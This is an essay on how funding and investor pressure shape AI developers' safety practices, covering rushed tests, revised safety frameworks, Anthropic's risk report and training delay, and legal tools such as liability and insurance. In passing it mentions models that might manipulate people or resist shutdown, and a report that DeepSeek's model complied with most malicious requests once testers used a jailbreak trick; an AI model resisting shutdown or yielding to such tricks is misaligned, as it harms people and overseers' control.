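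In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o, a model it released that May, into about a week. The company had invited staff to a launch party before it had the results. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the testers.

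The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one recalled that some dangerous abilities had turned up only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be partly true, but faster tests don't help much with problems that people find only after two months of exploring a model.

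These reports fit the prediction that testing gets shorter around funding rounds. OpenAI released its o3 model about two weeks after announcing the $40 billion round, so it was probably testing the model and negotiating with SoftBank at the same time. But OpenAI raised money so often that the timing may be a coincidence. The people who spoke to the Financial Times mostly blamed competition. OpenAI also released GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference, which would have been a reason to hurry even if OpenAI had needed no investors.

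Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was meeting its commitments. A late report is less serious than a missing test, but fundraising pressure doesn't explain the delay, since Google had no funding round to prepare for.

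### Promises that changed

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was in a position to know, but he didn't say that investors had asked OpenAI to put products ahead of safety.

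Developers have also rewritten their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any such decision.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its firm commitment not to train or release a model until it had safeguards to match the model's abilities. Under the new version of its framework, it would consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It would also publish regular reports on its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

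Anthropic announced the change twelve days after it closed a $30 billion funding round. If investors had insisted on looser rules, the change would probably have come before they invested, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. Kaplan's explanation is also nearly the same as the one in OpenAI's framework, which suggests that both companies were watching their rivals.

Some changes have made frameworks stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that manipulate people or might resist being shut down. The reports that Anthropic promised in 2026 also gave outsiders something to check, which soon caused the company some embarrassment.

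### The August risk report

Under Anthropic's framework, extra precautions apply if AI roughly doubles the normal pace of progress, which Anthropic calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The threshold addresses the danger that AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic also wrote a private version, which the nonprofit evaluator METR was able to read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

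The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. Work that would take 100 days at the old pace takes 50 days at a factor of 2 and a little under 51 at 1.97. Nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely, so "about 2" would have been a fairer summary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

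The public therefore read a more confident statement than METR did. Anthropic's reason for writing it that way can only be inferred. The company was already preparing to list its shares, so it had a reason to avoid news that its models had triggered extra safety rules. An innocent explanation is that Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. It would also have been unwise to show METR the number if it was trying to hide it. METR published its criticism on November 5, two weeks before the shares began trading.

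METR's main report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which limited how fully METR could explain its reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company protecting trade secrets for its shareholders would delete the same passages, so outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

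The listing may have made Anthropic more forthcoming, since a company that misleads buyers of its shares can expect to be sued. Rijo reports that on November 2, three days before METR published, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment, on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

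### A delay of at least six weeks

On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to improve its security and to make the model behave as people intend, and that no particular incident prompted the decision.

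Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' abilities to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It paused the launch of new frontier models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will now wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

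We can put a rough upper limit on what the training delay might cost. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. If growth at that rate stopped for six weeks and then resumed, revenue would afterwards be about 16 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, or nearly $3 billion lower in a quarter like the last one. The true cost is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models.

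Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that these developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The safety benefit looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and all of its rivals' work continue during the delay. A company can therefore give up much of its lead while barely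 changing when somebody builds a dangerous model.

The 14-day wait may matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. These are forecasts of something that has never happened, so comparing the two measures is more useful than relying on either figure. Preventing model theft also has value even if it doesn't delay anyone.

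### Does the delay count against investor pressure?

Anthropic's delay in AI training seems at first to be evidence that it did not trade safety for money, because investor pressure should push a company to hurry before a listing. Anthropic also told investors about the delay before they bought shares. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) shows that the company's prospectus of October 26 already mentioned a delay of more than a month, presumably the one that Amodei described in November.

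Anthropic told investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its views on safety could bring it closer scrutiny from the government.

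News of the delay evidently didn't deter many investors. On November 17, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 980 million at $83.

The share price after the listing is less informative. It fell below $83 on November 24 (Dina 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*), but that was six days before the essay. On the day of the essay, the shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Investors may have liked the essay, but they had known about a delay for a month, so we can't infer their opinion of it from the rise.

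The delay may also have suited investors. The prospectus described it as protection against the theft of the model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work. A thief who copied the weights would have a product that cost Anthropic a fortune to develop, so shareholders would bear much of the loss, unlike in an accident that hurts strangers. Amodei's essay added a second purpose, improving the model's alignment, which does more for outsiders.

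Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, read Anthropic's October prospectus as an effort to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei described the company as slowing down on its own. Anthropic may have emphasized different things to investors and to the public, although the main fact, the delay, was in both documents.

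Anthropic's investors also couldn't have stopped the delay, because the founders can outvote them on most matters and the company had plenty of cash. The delay is therefore weak evidence about what investors want and better evidence about what founders do when free to choose. It counts against the prediction that founder control makes a developer less careful, though it is only one case. It doesn't directly test the prediction about shorter testing, which is about the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

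OpenAI offers a partial comparison. It has postponed its own listing, probably until 2027, according to Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*. It paused training for two weeks after the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic delayed without such an incident, while preparing to list. A company can end a voluntary delay when a rival gets ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

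### Safety grades and who pays

If outside investors make developers careless, developers without outside investors should have better safety records. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to slow down, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their safety practices. The table shows each company's grade from December 2025 and its main source of money at the time.

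| Developer | Country | Paid for its models mainly with | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Outside investment | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | Outside investment | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | Parent company's profits | C |
| xAI | US | Outside investment | D |
| Z.ai | China | Outside investment | D |
| Meta | US | Its own profits | D |
| DeepSeek | China | Its founder's hedge fund | D |
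| Alibaba | China | Its own profits | D− |

The four developers with outside investors average about 1.7 on the usual scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1, and the other four average about 1.2. This is the opposite of what the investor account predicts, though with only eight companies the difference could easily be chance. The grades also depend partly on what companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a lot, and a developer that has to attract investors, customers and staff may be better at describing its safety work.

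DeepSeek is the most useful case. When the panel graded it, it had no venture investors to repay, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled both the company and the hedge fund that funded it. It still got a poor grade, and its models also did badly in direct tests. In September 2025 a US government testing center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The center had been asked to assess a foreign rival, which may have biased its findings, but the gap is too big for bias to explain much of it.

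DeepSeek shows that a developer can neglect safety without pressure from investors. Such pressure could still make other developers careless. Z.ai, which had outside investors, got the same grade as DeepSeek, so funding doesn't seem to explain much about how the Chinese developers handle safety either.

In 2025 Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how well 16 companies had kept the voluntary AI commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. On average the companies earned only a little over half the available points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, despite its investors' demands that year. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret, so the zeros may exaggerate how weak security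 was. Still, Anthropic's decision to delay a model for better security suggests that the weakness was real.

### Rivals, China and what leaders believe

Competition explains several of these episodes at least as well as investors do: GPT-4o's timing, the changes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, and perhaps Google's late report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of the two essays, Amodei wrote that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI worse. But competition is hard to separate from investment, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could not have afforded to compete with Google without outside money. Investors may therefore have made every developer hurry, including the ones they don't own.

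National rivalry gives developers another reason to keep building AI. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This argument suits a company with shares to sell, but people with nothing invested also make it. National rivalry would affect Google and DeepSeek as much as companies with outside investors, so it fits the grades better than funding alone does.

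Leaders' beliefs may explain the differences between companies with similar funding. Anthropic and xAI both relied on outside investors and had founders in control, yet Anthropic got a C+ and xAI a D. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

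Beliefs may also have less influence as more money comes to depend on AI. Delaney and colleagues left beliefs out of their analysis of why companies do safety research, partly because companies "may become increasingly profit-driven" as this happens. They expected companies to work on safety when it improved their reputation, satisfied regulators or made their products more useful. Anthropic's delay is consistent with that expectation, because it could improve the company's reputation and better security is useful to shareholders. A stronger test would be a delay that loses the company money, protects only outsiders and isn't announced until later.

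## How could law make safety pay for investors?

Investors favor safety when harm lowers the value of their shares. For the invented company in the earlier example, launching today was worth $150 million to the owners on average and waiting was worth $130 million, because the owners paid for none of the $200 million of damage that a failure would do to outsiders. If they had to pay more than $40 million of it, they would rather wait, since a 50 percent chance of paying $40 million costs $20 million on average. So a law can change investors' minds without charging them for all the harm a product does. But a company whose product has failed may have no money left to pay.

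### What lawsuits did to device makers

Customers punish some failures even when the law doesn't. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) cites research on car and drug recalls in which shareholders lost more than the company spent on repairing or replacing the products. Competitors also take advantage of recalls. The device maker Guidant recalled several of its best-selling defibrillators in 2005, after patients had died, and didn't submit another new one to the FDA for six years. Its two main competitors submitted new ones in quick succession. But a company loses sales only if its customers care about the harm, and the bus passengers in the earlier example weren't customers, so they could only sue.

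Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied how mass litigation, in which a federal court handles many similar claims together, affected 45 leading device makers between 1995 and 2020. Sixteen of the companies faced about 215,000 claims over 28 types of device. Cases lasted seven years on average, and while one was active, a defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same type. For other makers of that type of device, the drop was about half as large. The effect didn't spread to other types of device, and applications recovered around the second year after the case ended.

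Devices that companies introduced during litigation led to fewer reports of injury and death than earlier ones, and those introduced afterwards led to fewer still. A smaller share of the reports were serious. Galasso and Luo couldn't see how many units each company sold, so the lower counts might partly reflect doctors using the devices less or avoiding them for the sickest patients. But patents, which don't depend on sales, also showed companies working more on safety. This fits Rogers's suggestion that makers of deregulated devices became more careful because they had lost a legal defense.

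Lawsuits can also delay safer products. If a company redesigns a device during a case, the injured patients' lawyers may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that companies worry about this. States differ on whether courts allow such evidence. Legislators could reduce the delay by barring it, though lawyers might still find other ways to use a redesign.

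After the Supreme Court decided in 2008 that premarket approval of medical devices blocks many lawsuits, litigation over approved devices fell relative to litigation over high-risk devices cleared through the 510(k) process. If Congress requires approval for frontier AI models, it will have to decide whether approval also protects the developer in court. That protection would give investors one less reason to care about faults that reviewers miss.

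Lawsuits can do more damage to innovation when they target a company that earns little from the product. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo studied what happened when US companies that supplied polymers for medical implants suddenly faced a higher legal risk. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Large suppliers stood to lose far more in court than they could earn from implants, so they stopped selling to implant makers. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the suppliers patented as many polymers as before.

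An AI developer whose model thousands of other companies use is in a somewhat similar position to DuPont. If courts held it liable for any harm those companies caused with the model, it might refuse to supply the riskier ones, such as hospitals. But it would have more reason than DuPont had to keep supplying them, because selling access to models is its main business.

### Why owners can lose only what they paid

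If a court orders a company to pay more than it has, the company goes bankrupt and its shares become worthless. The victims normally can't collect the rest from the shareholders, or from the other companies in a venture fund's portfolio. This rule is called limited liability. Without it, someone who owned $1,000 of shares could lose her house because of decisions by managers she had never met, so few people would buy shares.

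Limited liability also means that damage beyond the company's value costs the owners nothing more. If a company can't pay for the damage it does, a fund that paid $10 million for its stake loses $10 million whether the damage is $50 million or $5 billion. The threat of a lawsuit should therefore deter a rich company more than a start-up. The companies in the litigation study were among the largest device makers, so we can't assume that start-ups would respond the same way.

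### Character.AI

Investors in the chatbot company Character.AI sold their stakes before the company faced lawsuits. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded it in 2021 after leaving Google, and its users talk to chatbots that often play celebrities or fictional characters. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024) reports that Google agreed in August 2024 to rehire both founders, license the company's models and buy out its venture investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion.

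That October, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, alleging that it was responsible for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families followed, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. They alleged that the chatbots had encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence, or had given children sexual content. The company then added links to mental health resources and barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with chatbots. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

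When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). The costs alone might have bankrupted the company, which spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025 while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

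Character.AI's platform sold at auction for over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash and that a court hearing is due in December. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's intellectual property. Together the two bids come to about 2 percent of the valuation at which Google bought out the venture investors. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, so anyone with a new claim may recover very little.

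A fund that bought shares at the $1 billion valuation and sold at $2.5 billion got back roughly two and a half times its money before any family had sued, and the bankruptcy couldn't reduce that profit. There is no evidence that the investors knew how dangerous the chatbots might be for some children, but if they had known, a slower and safer launch would have delayed them and protected the value of shares they were about to sell.

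The law can still affect investors who sell early by making the buyer liable. If Google had expected to share liability for the claims, it would presumably have offered less. Google did become a party to the settlement, and other companies may consider that risk when buying an AI start-up. Limited liability also doesn't protect founders from claims over their own conduct. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and de Freitas personally alongside the company. Suits like this could make founders more careful, but they don't expose venture funds to any new losses.

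### Making harm public

A buyer can't lower its offer to account for injuries it doesn't know about. For 20 years, an FDA program collected reports of medical device problems without publishing them. Galasso and Luo used it to compare public and unpublished reports, and found that companies with more public reports were more likely to face mass litigation, while additional unpublished reports made no difference. A public record of harm therefore seems to make the threat of a lawsuit much more credible.

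The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released about 6 million reports. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected device markets then fell by 17 percent. New devices were more incremental, but also safer and of higher quality. Companies were reacting mostly to what they learned about their competitors' products, and less to the loss of their own secrecy. This may be because companies planning similar devices learned how often such devices went wrong.

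It is hard to say whether patients gained overall. If a market would have had 100 new devices and instead got 83 safer ones, patients are probably better off if the missing 17 were near-copies of a faulty product, but they may be worse off if even one would have treated a disease that nothing else could. Kao and Cunningham found a smaller decline in markets without close substitutes, which is somewhat reassuring.

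US securities law already makes AI companies disclose some risks, but its purpose is to protect investors. A company must describe its material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, in its prospectus when it sells shares to the public and in its annual reports once it is publicly traded. Buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, which may be why Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could soon meet its own threshold for extra precautions. A private company such as OpenAI publishes much less, although it is also barred from lying to people who buy its shares.

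Disclosing only what is material to investors leaves out a lot of harm. An accident that cost $200 million would ruin a start-up, but a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose only about 0.013 percent of its value and might reasonably decide that investors didn't need to know. Damage that no court will make the company pay for may not be material at all. US law also lets companies stay silent about many material facts unless a specific rule requires disclosure or the omission makes another statement misleading. So disclosure to investors can't replace incident reports like those that California's SB 53 requires. The device evidence suggests that such reports would affect investors more if the state published them.

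### Paying for harm in advance

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for a risk while it still has its investors' money. Suppose the invented company must buy $50 million of insurance before it can launch. With a 50 percent chance of failure, a fair premium is $25 million. Launching today would then be worth $125 million to the owners and waiting would still be worth $130 million, so they would wait, even though the policy covers only a quarter of the possible damage. If they launched anyway and the product failed, the victims would get $50 million that the bankrupt company couldn't have paid.

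An insurer also has a reason to inspect the product, because it pays if the product fails. A company that can show good safety test results should get a lower premium, and investors would see that saving long before they sell their stakes.

The US nuclear industry has pooled accident liability for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators share the excess, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has some reason to worry about the others' safety. Frontier developers are few enough that a similar pool might work for them, although they would then have to pay for competitors' mistakes.

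Insurers have few records from which to price the risk of an AI model, whereas they know how often cars crash. Car crashes also happen more or less independently, while one fault in a popular model could lead to claims from thousands of its users at once. Setting the premium too low encourages reckless launches, and setting it too high keeps safe products off the market. If the premium doesn't depend on how careful a company is, insurance can make the company more careless, because the insurer will pay for the harm.

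Higher liability premiums don't necessarily stop companies from innovating. Galasso and Luo describe earlier research on large US companies in the 1980s, which found that higher premiums were correlated with more spending on research. This doesn't establish causation, but it counts against the idea that making companies pay for risk always reduces research.

### How to pay an auditor

An outside audit can reveal a fault before investors sell their stakes, but its value depends on who pays for it. Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be less thorough.

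A government could pay the auditors instead, but *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how easily this can go wrong. In their model, AI companies must use government-licensed private regulators. Each regulator decides whether to spend money on good tests, and the companies see its choice before deciding how careful to be.

Paying a regulator a bounty for each dangerous model it catches may make good tests profitable only while companies are careless. Suppose good tests cost $1 million a year, the bounty is $10 million, and a regulator with good tests has a 20 percent chance of catching a careless company. The regulator earns $2 million on average, so the tests are worth paying for. Once the companies become careful, the chance of catching one falls to 2 percent, and the regulator's average income falls to $200,000. The regulator then stops paying for good tests, and the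 companies can be careless again with little risk of being caught.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators a steady fee, which they lose if they turn out to have missed a danger they should have caught. With a $3 million fee, a regulator that pays for good tests keeps about $2 million. A regulator with poor tests and a 50 percent chance of being found out makes $1.5 million on average.

The scheme works only if the government can discover what the regulators missed, which is difficult when an AI model's harms are spread across millions of users. It may also slow companies down unnecessarily if the technology is fairly safe. The result comes entirely from a theoretical model, so we don't know whether real auditors and AI companies would respond as it predicts.

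### Clearance that runs out

A regulator could let a company start selling a medical device early but end that permission on a fixed date unless the company supplies confirming data from patients. The FDA's 510(k) clearance has no such date. For a fund with a deadline, time-limited clearance is much better than a long trial before the first sale, because revenue starts sooner. But the fund would no longer get full price for a product that nobody has tested properly.

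Suppose a device company with permanent clearance is worth $100 million to a buyer. Now suppose the clearance will lapse in three years unless the company completes a $5 million study, which has a 20 percent chance of showing that the device doesn't work. If it does, the buyer will get only $20 million, from three years of sales. The buyer should therefore offer about $79 million. Doubt about the device lowers the price even for a fund that sells the company before the study begins, while a fund that already has good data gets the full $100 million.

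Some drug approvals already expire unless they are renewed. The EU grants some medicines a conditional approval that lasts one year at a time while the company gathers more data. The FDA's accelerated approval doesn't lapse automatically, so the agency has to withdraw it, and companies can resist. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the US market until 2023, although a large trial published in 2019 had found no benefit. With an automatic end date, the company would have had to show that its drug should stay on sale.

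An end date on a product's clearance also creates problems. Patients may come to depend on the product, which puts pressure on the regulator to extend the date, and people with an implant will keep it even if its clearance lapses. For AI models, a three-year limit would hardly matter, because developers replace their models much sooner. The limit would have to be a few months, or the duty to supply data would have to pass to the next model. No study seems to have tested whether such a rule changes what venture funds support.

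### The provider and the companies that build on its model

Many people use AI through a product that one company has built on another company's model. Either company can pay for safety training, so lawmakers have to decide which one to put pressure on. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider that sells access to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Each firm's cost of producing one unit is

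*c* = *a* + *b* / *n*ᵝ

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training data behind the firm's version of the model, *a* is the cost with unlimited data, *b* is the extra cost of accidents when *n* is 1, and β is how quickly more data lowers the cost. If *a* is $10, *b* is $8 and β is 0.5, the cost is $18 with one unit of data, $14 with four and $12 with sixteen, so the first reductions in cost require the least additional data.

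The firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower costs takes sales from its competitors. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on safety and gains $1.2 million, of which $500,000 comes out of its competitors' profits. The firm's profit rises by $200,000, but the industry's total profit falls by $300,000. Customers may still benefit from the spending.

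A model provider's safety training helps every firm that uses the model, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. Suppose the training costs $4 million and would save ten firms $1 million each. If the provider can capture 30 percent of the savings, it would lose $1 million by doing the training, so it doesn't. The firms would gain by paying for the training together, but each one negotiates its own fee. So the provider may invest too little in safety, even if nobody outside the industry is at risk.

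| Intervention | Effect on safety investment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety for firms' products | Rises if the minimum is above what firms already do | Firms may stop using the model if the rule is too strict |
| Minimum safety for the provider's model, checked by audit | Rises or stays the same in total, even if firms cut their own spending | The provider may leave the market if the rule is too strict |
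| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits, which may slow adoption |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if the money goes to whoever is doing the training | Costs public money |

Tsoy notes that in a model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak safety rule can backfire and reduce investment. This doesn't happen in Tsoy's model, which represents competition and bargaining more fully. The provider also invests at least as much in safety when it charges a subscription as when it charges by the amount of text processed, because charging by use makes firms produce less and leaves a smaller gain to share.

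The main results cover only accidents that cost one of the companies money, so they leave out most harm to outsiders. The companies may spend more on safety than is good for the industry's profits and still spend too little to protect the public. The model also assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, and it excludes catastrophes by design.

### Harm that no company can pay for

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But if the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. They would turn down a worthwhile $5 billion precaution even if they knew that a court would hold the company fully responsible. Insurance doesn't solve this, because insurers can't pay $10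 trillion either.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack that does $10 million of damage but might well have shut down a national power grid, the developer would pay for the damage and for some of the additional risk. The owners would therefore pay while the company still has money. The proposal works only if a smaller accident happens first and a jury can judge how much worse it could have been.

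The threat of lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for faults, because lawyers may later obtain the results and use them in court. A developer that never tests whether its model can help make a weapon has no damaging results to hand over. A rule requiring these tests would prevent this, and a court could also treat a failure to test as negligence.

For the largest risks, it may be more effective to stop a developer from releasing a model until it has shown the model is safe enough. The owners then lose money every week the evidence is missing, whether or not they would ever have to pay for a disaster. They would want the developer to finish the tests quickly, but would also have a reason to lobby for easier ones.

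## What can funders themselves do?

Funders have the most influence over a company before they invest, but they rarely seem to have used it to ask for safety tests. They could write such tests into contracts now, without waiting for legislation. But hardly anyone has studied whether this works, and the most elaborate safeguard at Anthropic relies on people with no financial stake in the company.

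### Before the investment

Investors normally do due diligence before they buy, checking a company's accounts, patents and customers. Wan and Nkamga's *What if this is an unsafe product?* extends these checks to device recalls, with a checklist written for Greenwheel, the research team of the asset manager Redwheel. The checklist covers, for example, whether a company can trace its products, has rehearsed a recall, and has an autonomous team in charge of corrections. A Redwheel fund manager writes that he is already using the research with a company he has invested in, after the FDA found problems with the company's plan for correcting faults. He doesn't report whether the company changed anything.

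Wan and Nkamga cite research in which a 2 percent increase in the chief executive's shareholding was associated with a 26-day delay in starting a recall. But Bendig and colleagues summarize a study that found fewer recalls at companies whose managers owned more shares. Both findings could be true if managers with more to lose make safer products but are slower to admit a fault. An investor should therefore ask when the company first heard of each problem and when it acted, as well as how many recalls it has had. An investor in an AI developer could ask the same about problems that testers reported.

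In November 2023, more than 35 venture firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI drawn up by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs. They agreed, among other things, to encourage the companies they fund to forecast risks and test their products. The commitments don't oblige a fund to turn down a company that refuses to do so. No one appears to have published an audit of whether the signatories kept their commitments.

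Research on an older and much larger pledge, the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, is discouraging. Kim and Yoon, in *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG*, found that US mutual funds attracted more money after their managers signed, but did not shift their holdings toward companies with better environmental and social ratings. Those ratings are a crude measure, and mutual funds have less influence over a company than a venture fund with a board seat. Still, if signing a pledge attracts money whether or not the signatory keeps it, then signing is weak evidence of how the signatory will behave.

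### In the contract

A contract is more binding than a pledge, and investors already know how to make payments depend on results. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examined 213 venture investments and found that contracts often tied money or control to measurable achievements, such as FDA approval.

The known milestones in AI deals reward other things. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached agreed stages. This gives Anthropic a reason to install computers quickly. A milestone for safety could use the same kind of clause. For the heart-monitoring patch in the earlier example, it might read:

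> The investors will pay $4 million, whatever the results, when an independent statistician delivers the results of a study of at least 500 patients that follows a plan the company registered in advance. They will pay another $8 million if the patch detected at least 95 percent of the dangerous heart rhythms that a hospital monitor recorded. The company will not sell the patch before the statistician reports. If the study has to pause to protect patients, every deadline in this agreement moves back by the length of the pause. The investors can waive the study only if the independent director agrees.

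The first payment rewards the company for finding out whether the patch works. If all $12 million depended on a good result, a company with borderline results would have a strong reason to leave out patients whose results might hurt its case. The rule about deadlines stops the investors from punishing the company for being careful. An AI developer's contract could require a report from outside testers 30 days before release, though the parties would find it harder to agree on a passing score.

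Without the clause about waivers, investors and founders could drop a milestone whenever they both wanted to launch. The people the product might hurt aren't parties to the contract, so they can't enforce it. No study seems to have compared companies with validation milestones to similar companies without them.

Investors can also reserve money for testing. A fund that invests $10 million could put $2 million in a separate account that the company may spend only on following patients after launch. The account would stay with the company when the fund sold its stake, so the tests wouldn't depend on whether the next owner chose to fund them. As far as we know, OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power to one safety team had no such protection.

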